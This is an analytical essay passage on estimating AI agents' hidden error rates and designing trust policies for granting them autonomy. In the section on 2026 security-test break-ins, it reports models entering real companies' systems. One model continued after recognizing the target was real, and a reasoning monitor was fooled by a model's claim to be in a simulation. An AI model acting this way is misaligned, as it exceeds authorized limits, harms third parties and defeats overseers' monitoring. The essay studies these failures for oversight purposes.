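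When an audit of n actions finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(n × s) on the error rate, where s is the share of errors the auditor catches. If the auditor catches 80% of errors and finds none in 188 actions, the bound is 2%. In the earlier example, where φ was 0.15, the same bound took 1,000 unaudited actions.

Most actions are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can inflate the estimated error rate. Suppose 2% of actions contain an error, and the auditor catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the clean actions. Out of 1,000 actions, the auditor flags 16 real errors and about 20 clean actions. If the team adjusted for the 80% catch rate but had no second person check each flag, it would estimate an error rate of about 4.5%.

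The sample has to be random because an auditor who picks suspicious-looking changes will find a higher error rate than there is among all changes. A team can still audit risky actions more often if it estimates the total errors in each group separately. Suppose it audits all 50 failover settings and a random tenth of the other 950 changes, and finds two errors in the first group and three in the second. The estimated total is 2 + 30 = 32, before any correction for errors that the auditor missed.

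### Planting known faults

To measure s, a team can plant faults in a copy of the work and see how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds k of m planted faults, s is about k/m. When the auditor also finds x real errors in the same work, the estimated number of real errors is

x × m/k

Suppose the team plants 20 faults among the 200 audited actions, and the auditor finds 16 of them along with the four real errors. The estimate is then 4 × 20/16, or five real errors in the sample, an error rate of 2.5%. With only 20 planted faults, the auditor's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That uncertainty alone would put the error rate between 2.1% and 3.6%.

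The method assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but they're often easier. If the auditor catches 80% of the planted faults but only 40% of the real errors, the true error rate is 5%, twice the estimate. A team can make the test more realistic by reintroducing errors that the agent made, especially ones that took a long time to surface, though this still leaves out the kinds of errors that nobody has found.

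### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works for errors. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ errors, and b of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂/b

Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same 500 actions. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds ten, including six that the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so those ten are probably about half of all the errors, which gives an estimated total of 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about four errors were missed by both.

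This works only if an error found in one search is no more or less likely to be found in the other. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose two reviewers each have a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. Each reviewer finds 12 on average, and about eight of these are the same. The formula gives a total of about 17 errors when there are 40. The reviewers would think they had one or two errors left to find when there were about 24.

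The opposite happens if the reviewers specialize. If one looks mainly at security and the other at the user interface, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

False alarms also raise the capture-recapture estimate, because two reviewers rarely make the same mistake. Paina and colleagues had people check 100 entries in their own list of bugs, and the reviewers rejected 12. An AI model rejected 17 of the same 100, including six of those 12. From these counts, capture-recapture would estimate 34 bad entries. If only the six rejected by both were bad, that estimate would be more than five times the true number. The researchers found that the two sets of verdicts agreed little more than chance would predict, and they kept the whole list.

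### What AI models find and what maintainers fix

That list contained 2,457 bugs that were already in the 20 projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When the researchers asked a model to audit a whole project in one session, it found fewer than 1% of them. Splitting each project into small groups of files, with a separate session for each group, raised the share found roughly tenfold. Even so, the best of the ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8%.

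At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug on the list, but most of the others were real bugs too. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports on which it could reach a verdict. A person who graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of those that both could decide. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the valid reported bugs unfixed for at least a decade.

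The models mostly found different kinds of bugs than maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' reports and 9.9% of the fixes. Code that failed to handle a type of input it was supposed to support made up 7.7% of the reports and 18.0% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment or that someone has to see on screen to notice. The models mainly read code, and an audit done that way will miss many of the errors users later run into.

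But the models were not detectably more likely to find bugs that maintainers fixed early than bugs they fixed late. This is encouraging for anyone judging a new agent, because ordinary use reveals fast-surfacing errors first, and these searches showed no such bias, at least over 18 months.

The same data show how badly capture-recapture can go wrong. On average, 57% of the reports from one medium-effort run of Luna also appeared in another run. With about 2,774 reports per run, the formula gives an estimated total of about 4,900. But Luna found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, so using Luna and the maintainers as the two searches gives about 36,500. The first estimate is probably too low because two runs of one model tend to find the same things, while the second is probably too high because models and maintainers find different things.

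Switching to another company's model doesn't solve this, because it tends to miss the same bugs. In one comparison, another model had an 87% chance of finding a maintainer-fixed bug if all nine Luna runs had found it, but a 5% chance if none of them had.

The paper itself estimates the total from the pace of the fixes. The researchers tried several distributions, and a lognormal, which has a long tail, fitted best. They estimate that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the old bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. The 2,457 fixed so far would be 26% to 34% of the ten-year total. Like an actuary's tail factor, this estimate depends on assumptions about what happens after the data end. It also leaves out bugs that maintainers never fix.

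### When a new search reaches old work

Finding a bug late changes the record of whoever wrote the code. For example, the 2006 commit that caused the memory leak in the Linux kernel's netfilter code counted as clean for 19 years. A better search tool can reveal bugs in thousands of commits at once. The number of known errors then jumps in both old and new cohorts, as in the earlier example of better monitoring, but for many authors.

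Comparisons can go wrong if the new tool has examined only some of the work. Suppose a team runs it on code that people wrote ten years ago, bringing the known errors in that code to 40 per 1,000 commits. The team's AI agent has ten known errors per 1,000 commits, but nobody has run the tool on its code. The old code might also have had ten known errors per 1,000 commits before the search.

Work deserves more trust after a search finds no errors in it, but how much more depends on s, the share of errors the search catches. The earlier formula for the chance that an action with no known error contains one anyway still applies, with s in place of F(a). If 2% of actions contain an error and the search catches 80% of them, this chance is 0.4%. If the search catches only a fifth, roughly the share of maintainer-fixed bugs that the best model found, the chance is 1.6%, not much lower than the 2%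 before the search.

### Break-ins that surfaced months later

In July 2026, several AI developers learned that their models had entered the systems of real organizations during security tests. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target inside a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration had left some of the environments provided by the testing company Irregular connected to the internet.

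| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it became public | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | The earliest in April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth | January 2026 | August | September | Collecting transcripts for an outside investigation |
| Google, three incidents | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September | A notice from Irregular |
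| Meta, one incident | Not stated | Late July | 5 August | A notice from Irregular |

OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started reviewing its own tests. A day after that, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so without the review these errors might never have been recorded.

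The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. On 20 July, when Anthropic knew of no such incident, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of one in 47,000, half the rate Anthropic found four days later. The bound would have been worthless because nobody had searched the runs for intrusions.

Anthropic explains in its September assessment that the review's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January, six to eight months earlier.

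Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its security tests. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The known incidents tested the search as planted faults would, but with only four, a search that catches just 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding them all. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like, so its search may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

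Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's review probably led to the discoveries at Google and Meta too. Google thought its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them about seven weeks after learning of them. For people outside the company, this delay added to the two or three months Google had taken to find out.

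Meta blames the misconfiguration and gives no date for the intrusion in its statement, included in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the labs' incidents in May. That can't be right for Anthropic's, so it is weak evidence of when Meta's happened.

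Constantin argues that one faulty test setup was mainly a supplier management problem. In July, Anthropic similarly described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had also tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and continued anyway. The misconfiguration made that possible but doesn't excuse the decision to continue, so the error belongs in the model's record. Sabin reports that Google's model, by contrast, stopped when it realized it had reached real companies.

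Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The type that reads a model's written reasoning missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation. An auditor who relies on an agent's explanation can likewise repeat the agent's mistake.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a separate incident in its own tests. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, quotes the institute as saying it contained the problem within roughly an hour of discovery. That hour began at discovery, so it doesn't measure how long the activity had gone unnoticed.

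### Proof instead of waiting

A team can rule out some kinds of errors with a proof instead of searching for them. A machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies each step, shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found.

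If a proof rules out memory errors in a function, none can surface later, even if the agent wrote the function this morning. Ten years of use without a crash would be weaker evidence, because users might never have tried an input that causes one.

But a proof covers only the property it states. For one of the project's libraries, written for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. Likewise, a proof that the date-conversion script never crashes would be correct even though the script swaps the day and the month. People can also state the wrong property, and they have to run a new check when the code changes.

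A proof rules out one kind of error in an agent's track record but doesn't change the estimated rate of the others. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions contain a memory error and another 1.5% contain some other error. If the agent has to prove that each change has no memory errors before it goes in, its true error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The team still has to search for the remaining errors or wait for them to surface.

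### Why audited agents look worse

One objection to audits is that they punish the agents that people check most carefully. This is true of the raw counts. If a team audits a share f of an agent's actions, and each audit catches a share s of the errors that haven't surfaced by themselves, the observed fraction rises from φ to

φ + (1 − φ) × f × s

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 actions in a month with a true error rate of 2%, and φ is 0.15 without audits. If nobody audits the first agent, people will know of about three of its 20 errors. If the team audits half of the second agent's actions and catches 80% of the errors in them, it will know of about ten. The second agent will look more than three times as error-prone, although the two are equally good.

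The same thing happened with the security tests. As of 17 September, Anthropic had made four incidents public and Google none. Google's three incidents had happened in May, and Google had known about them since July.

The remedy is to record the errors that audits find separately from those that surface by themselves, and to compare agents only on the audit results. If the team audits 500 randomly chosen actions by each agent, it will find about eight errors per agent. Since an audit catches 80% of the errors it examines, the estimated error rate is 8 / (500 × 0.8), or 2%, for both agents. An unaudited agent's error rate is then treated as unknown rather than low, so its owner gains nothing by avoiding an audit.

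Equal audits are still unfair if the auditor is better at spotting one agent's mistakes. Suppose both agents have a true error rate of 2%, but one gets arithmetic wrong and the other forgets to handle some types of input. An auditor who catches 80% of the first kind of error and 40% of the second will find twice as many errors by the first agent. To correct for this, the team has to plant faults of both kinds and measure s, the share the auditor catches, separately for each.

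## The argument from a clean record to more autonomy

A trust policy is a rule that sets how much an agent may do unsupervised, on the basis of evidence about it. That evidence is often a track record with few known errors. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, put the reasoning plainly: people can step in less often once a system has been consistently accurate and reliable. They compare this with self-driving cars, which began with aids that still required the driver's hands on the wheel. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

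1. The agent has performed n actions.
2. People know of few errors in them, or none.
3. The known errors reflect the errors the agent made.
4. The agent's future work will resemble its past work.
5. So the agent can work with less supervision.

Cheng and colleagues add that a team should reduce supervision based on measurable improvements, not assumptions. But relying on a measured error rate also means assuming that the known errors reflect the errors made.

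### Which premises fail

Late-surfacing errors weaken that premise the most. If the observed fraction φ is 0.15, people know of only about one error in seven.

People may know of few errors by an agent because they blamed another agent for its mistakes. Parakh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied people who worked with several AI agents on a task with delayed outcomes. The participants often failed to identify the actions that had caused a failure and blamed the wrong agent. They then revised decisions that had little to do with the problem.

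Doubting an assistant's individual claims doesn't make up for missing feedback about its errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants got no feedback on whether an assistant's claims were true. They were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones, yet they later trusted the unhelpful assistant as much as others trusted the helpful one. The paper suggests that people may need outside confirmation before they lower their opinion of the assistant itself. When an error surfaces late, that confirmation comes late or never.

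Promotion undermines the premise that future work will resemble past work. Suppose 1% of an agent's drafts contain an error and a reviewer stops 80% of those drafts before they are executed. About 0.2% of the executed actions then contain an error, and with a φ of 0.15 the observed error rate is 0.03%. If the team stops reviewing drafts because of this record, the true error rate of executed actions rises to 1%, more than 30 times the observed rate.

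Less supervision also means that errors surface more slowly. In the earlier example, dropping the periodic reviews would cut the observed error rate by more than half, and the team could easily take this as proof that it was right to trust the agent.

### A 30-day trial

Suppose an agent with a true error rate of 1% performs 300 actions in a 30-day trial, ten a day. Its team will give it more autonomy if no errors are known at the end. On average, the agent will make three errors.

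If every error showed at once, the agent would pass only by getting all 300 actions right. The chance of that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If latency is exponential with a mean of 90 days, φ is 0.15, and the chance of passing is about

(1 − 0.01 × 0.15)^300 = 64%

The next table adds a much better agent, with a true error rate of 0.1%, and the latencies assumed earlier for different kinds of error.

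| How errors surface | φ after 30 days | Chance of promotion if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 5% | 74% |
| Like crashes in continuously fuzzed code | 0.76 | 10% | 80% |
| After 90 days on average | 0.15 | 64% | 96% |
| Like ordinary bugs in a large codebase | 0.09 | 76% | 97% |
| Like security vulnerabilities | 0.01 | 97% | over 99% |

The trial is useful only to the extent that the two agents' chances of promotion differ. Suppose half of all candidates have the 1% error rate and half have the 0.1% rate. If errors show at once, about 6% of the promoted agents have the 1% rate. If errors take 90 days on average to surface, the share is 40%. If they surface as security vulnerabilities do, it is 49%, close to the 50% that would result from promoting everyone.

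A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the trial already allows no known errors. With a mean latency of 90 days, the 1% agents that pass have an average of 2.6 hidden errors in their trial work, and 92% have at least one. If people keep looking for errors as hard as before, an error from the trial will surface within the next 30 days for about half of these agents, and within 90 days for about four in five. By then the agents will have been working with less supervision for weeks.

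### What trust policies count as evidence

Some policies treat a person's approval of an agent's work as evidence that the agent is ready for more autonomy. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) sorts agents into four ranks, from intern to principal. A junior agent recommends actions, and a person approves each one. It can become a senior agent after at least four weeks if people have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. But an acceptance records only what the reviewer thought at the time, so it counts as a success even if the reviewer missed an error.

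A senior agent acts first and notifies people afterwards. It can become a principal after at least eight weeks with an accuracy above 99% and no critical incidents. This minimum gives errors some time to surface, but it is the same for every kind of work. Suppose a senior agent takes ten actions a day and 0.5% of them contain a critical error. If each error caused an incident at once, the agent would have about a 6% chance of completing eight weeks without an incident. If errors took an average of 90 days to cause incidents, the chance would be about 49%. The framework also requires security tests before promotion, which may find some errors that nobody has run into yet. The Cloud Security Alliance has since built the four ranks into its wider governance scheme for agents (*Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, 2026).

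In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) decide whether to promote an agent on a skill partly by its correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. They divide the agent's work on each skill into successive batches. The latest batch's correction rate must be below a limit and lower than the rate three batches earlier, and a person must approve the promotion. They warn that a low rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting test errors from time to time.

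Delay can make an agent seem to meet the requirement to improve. Suppose each batch covers 30 days, the true error rate stays at 2%, and errors surface after 90 days on average. If the team adds late corrections to the batch in which the agent did the work, the latest batch has a correction rate of 0.3%, compared with 1.4% for the batch three earlier. The agent's error rate appears to have fallen by more than three-quarters. If the team instead finalizes each batch's rate when the batch ends, it never counts late corrections.

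Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, want decisions about an agent's autonomy to rest on evidence from checks instead of opinions. They studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent, and estimate that 23.4% of the episodes with code edits ended without any check after the last edit. Of the tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing, 57.8% had no check between the edit and that claim. They propose five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended, with more evidence required at each level. For example, an agent could hand back edits without step-by-step approval only if each claim of completion was backed by a check or flagged as unchecked.

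Such a rule should catch many errors that show as soon as the program runs. But in this system "verified" means only that a check ran after the last edit, and the prototype doesn't yet record whether the check passed. Even a passing test can't rule out an error it doesn't cover. The system keeps a log that links each change to the session that made it, which should help people attribute a late error to the right agent. Khan and K S also propose that an agent should automatically lose its level if evidence from live use gets bad enough.

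### How authority rises and falls

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own trust level. On the lowest level, "shadow", the agent only drafts actions. On "assist", a person approves each action, and on "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts alone while a person spot-checks the results. On "full", the agent acts freely and people audit the work afterwards. A sales agent might assess new leads with full autonomy but only draft contract terms.

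Giving each skill its own autonomy level makes sense when errors surface at different speeds. A bad sales reply may lose a customer within days, but a bad contract clause may do no harm until there is a dispute. The drawback is that each skill has a shorter record than the agent as a whole. Under Larsen and Moghaddam's proposal, only a person can raise a level, though software may lower one after a severe regression. They leave open how outcomes should otherwise change a level, so their proposal doesn't settle how long to wait for a skill's errors to surface before raising its level.

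Many policies let an agent gain authority slowly and lose it quickly. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested such a policy, TRAP, in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. It combines estimates of trust, stability and risk into one score and assigns the agent one of six levels of authority. The level rises after three consecutive scores that clear the next threshold by a margin of 0.05. It falls only when the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step.

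In 100 simulated runs, the score fell sharply for 20 time steps. When the fall was sudden, TRAP gave the agent more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 steps. When the same fall took 5 to 20 steps, the agent kept too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps. A symmetric rule, which required three consecutive readings to raise or lower authority, left the agent with too much authority for about 10 steps in both cases.

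Late errors often make a trust score fall gradually. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in a month and people know of only three by the end of it. If the mean latency is 90 days, the other 17 will at first surface at a rate of about one every five days. A trust score based on known errors would fall a little each time, and each drop might be too small to lower the agent's authority. Errors with a shared trigger, such as wrong failover settings, would produce a sudden drop, but only after the damage was done. Shihab and colleagues used artificial signals rather than a real agent, so their figures show how the rule behaves, not how often this happens in practice.

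Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals more directly with the premise that future work will resemble past work. Under this approach, an agent keeps its authority only while the evidence behind it is valid and applies to current conditions. For example, a team may have tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the market becomes volatile, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the system might lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval. It can also cancel trades that it approved under the old limits but hasn't carried out.

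Shajari tested this in a prototype with a simulated broker and notes that the protection works only if the system observes the relevant change. The system cannot observe a hidden error, so if a clean record is part of the evidence, it treats that record as valid until the first error surfaces, however many errors the agent has made.

### How users extend trust in practice

Individual users also give agents more freedom over time, without any formal policy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which by default requires users to approve each action but lets them switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

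Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic reads these figures as a sign that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent and are still watching it. It suggests that trust builds steadily, but adds that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to their taste. People who had bad experiences may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions.

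Users can interrupt only when something looks wrong while the agent is working, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. An undefined variable in a method that nobody has called yet gives them no reason to interrupt. The approval figures also cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so even the most experienced users had at most five months to discover late errors. If the bugs in their code surfaced as slowly as ordinary kernel bugs, people would have found only about a fifth after five months of steady work.

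### Selection for late errors

A trial that counts known errors favors agents whose errors surface late. Suppose two groups of 100 agents take the 30-day trial, all with a true error rate of 1%. Errors surface after 10 days on average in the first group and after 300 days in the second. About 13 agents in the first group pass, compared with 86 in the second.

The candidates' errors had a mean latency of 155 days, but the promoted agents' errors had a mean latency of about 262 days. A team that measured latency on all candidates would therefore overestimate φ for the agents it promoted. A slow agent, whose errors surface late, would also pass the trial with a true error rate of 14% about as often as a fast agent with a rate of 1%.

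This can happen without anyone intending it. A team may try several versions of an agent's instructions and keep the one with the fewest known errors. If one version makes the agent catch and ignore exceptions, as Claude Code did in ArchiveBox, some crashes turn into silent failures and the count of known errors falls. Larsen and Moghaddam measure success mainly by how long an agent takes to reach full autonomy. That could add to the problem, because skills whose errors surface late will tend to reach it soonest. They propose checking this measure against regressions and rollbacks, but people can count those only after an error has surfaced.

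In finance, people can exploit the same weakness on purpose. Marginal Revolution's *Hedge fund wizards* (2008) summarizes a warning by the economists Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young about fund managers who sell "naked puts". The seller of a put collects a fee and promises to buy an asset at a set price if the other side asks. The put is naked if the seller has nothing to offset the loss when the price collapses. Managers who sell naked puts will probably earn above-average returns for a while, at a small risk of disaster that investors can't see in the returns so far.

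Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of gaining 11% in a year and a 10% chance of losing everything. On average it gains nothing. But if many managers make this bet every year, after five years 59% of them will have gained 11% every year.

Foster and Young (2010) prove in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that managers without better information or forecasting ability can game any pay scheme that rewards unusually good results, capturing a sizable part of the fees meant for managers with real skill. The effect remains substantial even if investors postpone payments, reserve the right to take back bonuses, or penalize poor performance.

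Postponing payment is much like imposing a waiting time, and taking back a bonus is much like demoting an agent after a late error. But the theorem is about pay, so it doesn't prove that every trust policy fails. Foster and Young contrast pay schemes with performance measures, some of which managers can't manipulate. A team can also examine an agent's work directly, whereas an investor may see only a fund's returns. Most agents presumably don't choose when their errors surface, although a vendor that earns more from autonomous agents might have reason to prefer late errors to early ones.

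The later paper *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* also describes strategies with very rare, large losses as a good way to pass off luck as skill. It looks for contracts that would remove the incentive to use them.

### If most errors surface quickly

One objection is that the delay is usually too short to matter. Many of a coding agent's mistakes crash the program the first time the code runs, and continuous fuzzing takes about five days to find half of the crashes it can detect. If 80% of an agent's errors surface on the day it makes them, φ is at least 0.8. In the 30-day trial, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. That difference would hardly justify a new trust policy.

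This is right for such errors. A team whose agent works on a busy, well-tested program can learn within weeks whether it often makes mistakes that crash the program. But the claim that 80% of errors surface quickly is hard to establish from known errors, because most of the slow ones haven't been found yet.

Even if the figure is right at first, it changes as the team improves the agent. Suppose the team adjusts the agent until it stops making the kinds of errors that surface quickly. Its true error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, a real improvement, but all of the remaining errors are slow to surface. If they take 900 days on average, the agent now passes the trial 99% of the time. An agent with ten times as many slow errors would pass 91% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence about the errors that remain.

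Errors can also go days without a chance to surface. Khan and K S found 292 cases in which one session read a file that another session had changed, with a median gap of 8.8 days. In half of these cases, an error that shows only when somebody returns to the file would stay hidden at least that long. The data come from one developer, so other teams' gaps may be quite different.

### If late errors matter less

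A stronger defense of the clean record is that many errors are hidden but they do little harm. An error that nobody notices for a year probably hasn't caused anything terrible in that time. It may disappear before it does any harm, as nearly half of the planted changes did in the study by Sohn and colleagues. In the Linux kernel, the faults most likely to cause a crash had the shortest lifetimes, so those that remain may be milder on average. Most of what agents do can also be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If this defense is right, a team that cares about harm should give late errors little weight, and a clean record is nearly as good as it looks.

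This reasoning is convincing for a dormant bug in a script that somebody will delete next month, but much less so for errors that do damage from the start without anyone noticing. A script that corrupts 50 records a day will have damaged 250 if someone notices after five days, and 15,000 if someone notices after 300. This reasoning also doesn't cover wrong emergency settings, which surface when they can do the most damage.

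Whether an action can be undone also depends on how soon somebody tries. Anthropic had Claude classify each action separately, and gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible one. A wrong database update can be reversible on the day the agent makes it but irreversible a month later, once the last correct backup is gone. The share of irreversible actions would therefore be higher if one judged reversibility as of the date people discover the error.

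Late discovery also gives an agent more time to repeat its mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a date format once in every 100 actions, and so makes three errors in the 300-action trial. Nobody notices them, so the team lets the agent act without prior approval and raises its workload to 100 actions a day. If someone discovers the problem 90 days later, the agent will have made about 90 more errors.

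## Rules that allow for errors not yet seen

A trust policy can allow for hidden errors by giving recent work less weight as evidence and by limiting how many such errors can pile up. For example, the agent that performed 300 actions in a 30-day trial, with a true error rate of 1% and a φ of 0.15, has made about three errors, about 2.5 of which are still unseen.

### Weighting each action

A team can weight each action by F(a), the share of errors that surface by age a. With a mean latency of 90 days, yesterday's action counts as 0.01 of an action, a month-old one as 0.28 and a year-old one as 0.98. The agent's 300 actions then add up to 45. If nobody has found an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3/45, or 6.7%, instead of the 3/300, or 1%, it would give without the weights.

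If the team wants that bound to be 1% before it promotes the agent, the weighted count has to reach 300, which takes 85 days and 850 actions at ten a day. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting that far without a known error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. These chances are the same as in a 30-day trial where every error shows immediately, so the weighting makes up for the delay, but the trial takes 55 days longer.

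The rule fails if the team's latency estimates are wrong. If errors take 900 days on average to surface, the 850 actions should count as 39 instead of 300, and the agent with a 1% error rate passes 68% of the time. For errors that surface only when something triggers them, an action's weight should depend on exposure instead of age, so a failover setting counts as zero until a failover has used it.

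Weighting also does nothing about the hidden errors themselves. By day 85, the 1% agent has made an average of 8.5 errors, of which 5.5 are still unseen.

### Capping open outcomes

An action's outcome is open while an error in it could still surface. A team can weight each action by 1 − F(a), so a new action counts as 1 and a 62-day-old action counts as one half. After the trial, the agent's 300 actions add up to 255 open outcomes.

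If the team sets a cap of 100, the agent reaches it on day 11, after about 106 actions. From then on it can act only as fast as its old actions age, which is about 1.1 times a day. By day 30 it has performed 128 actions instead of 300, so people have to do the other 172, and about one error is hidden instead of 2.5.

A cap on open outcomes works even if the team doesn't know the agent's error rate. On average, 100 open outcomes contain one hidden error if the rate is 1% and five if it is 5%, so the team can set the cap based on how many hidden errors it could handle.

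But a cap slows learning. The weighted count is 28 after 30 days instead of 45, and takes nine months to reach 300. In the long run, a cap of 100 allows 100/τ actions a day, where τ is the mean latency in days. For security vulnerabilities, which have a mean latency of four years, that is 25 actions a year, which is close to a ban.

People can also get around a cap by putting more into each action. A 36,537-line pull request like Devin's would count as one action. If the agent copies one faulty template into all 100 open actions, all 100 are wrong.

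### Auditing before promotion

An audit can find errors before they surface on their own. If the team audits all 300 actions and the auditor catches 80% of the errors that are still hidden, the share of errors found rises from 15% to 83%. The weighted count on day 30 is then 249, and the chance that an agent with a 1% error rate passes falls from 64% to 8%. At 20 minutes per action, the audit takes 100 hours.

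This table compares the rules on day 30. The last column applies if nobody, including the auditor, has found an error.

| Rule | Actions performed | Hidden errors if p = 1% | Weighted count | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 300 | 2.5 | not used | 1.0% (too low) |
| Weighted count | 300 | 2.5 | 45 | 6.7% |
| Weighted count and a cap of 100 | 128 | 1.0 | 28 | 11% |
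| Weighted count and an audit of every action | 300 | 0.5 | 249 | 1.2% |

Audits also make a cap less restrictive. If an auditor checks every action as the agent performs it, a cap of 100 allows 5.6 actions a day instead of 1.1. The benefit of audits depends on the auditor's skill. An auditor who catches only a fifth of the hidden errors raises the weighted count to 96, which gives an upper bound of 3.1%.

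### Staged release

Software companies face a similar problem whenever they release a change. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described its practice to the US standards agency NIST. A change first goes to a single machine ("one box") that handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. It then spreads through groups of regions, first to a quiet region, then to a busy one where customers are likely to use all the new code.

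After each stage, AWS pauses for what it calls bake time. The pause typically lasts at least an hour after a one-box stage, 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the old version. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

About 62% of crashes in continuously fuzzed code surface within a week, but only 7% or 8% of errors with a mean latency of 90 days do. Staged release therefore mostly limits the damage from errors that surface quickly. It suits AWS because most of AWS's bad releases are easy to reverse, unlike an email that an agent has sent to a customer.

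AWS also requires a minimum amount of use during the pause, such as 100 requests to a particular function. If a fault breaks one request in 50, there is an 87% chance that 100 requests will reveal it. If it breaks one in 10,000, the chance is 1%.

A rule's effect depends on what the team counts. In the Google Cloud outage, the new quota check reached every region without running. A rule that required 100 runs of that check would have stopped the release in the first region, but a rule that required 100 requests of any kind would have allowed it to continue.

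A team could extend an agent's authority in the same way, starting with one small office or service and expanding only after enough time and relevant use. Changes to settings need the same care as changes to code. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* notes that any change to settings may activate a latent code defect, and AWS sends settings through the same stages as code.

When a change is urgent, AWS shortens the pauses and adds other safeguards. Very senior engineers examine the change, people watch the release, and the team keeps other changes out of the pipeline. Similarly, a team in a hurry to promote an agent could shorten the wait but require a full audit and a lower cap.

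### Separate records and "proven in use"

A team should keep separate records for kinds of work whose errors surface at different speeds. Suppose 200 of the agent's 300 actions were changes to continuously fuzzed code, where only crashes matter, and 100 were ordinary changes to a large codebase. After 30 days without a known error, the weighted counts are 152 for the fuzzed code and 9 for the ordinary changes, which give upper bounds of 2% and 33%. Pooling the records would give a single upper bound of 1.9% and hide this difference.

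Some of these shorter records will never justify a promotion. Larsen and Moghaddam would keep certain actions, such as legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds, under human control however good the agent's record is.

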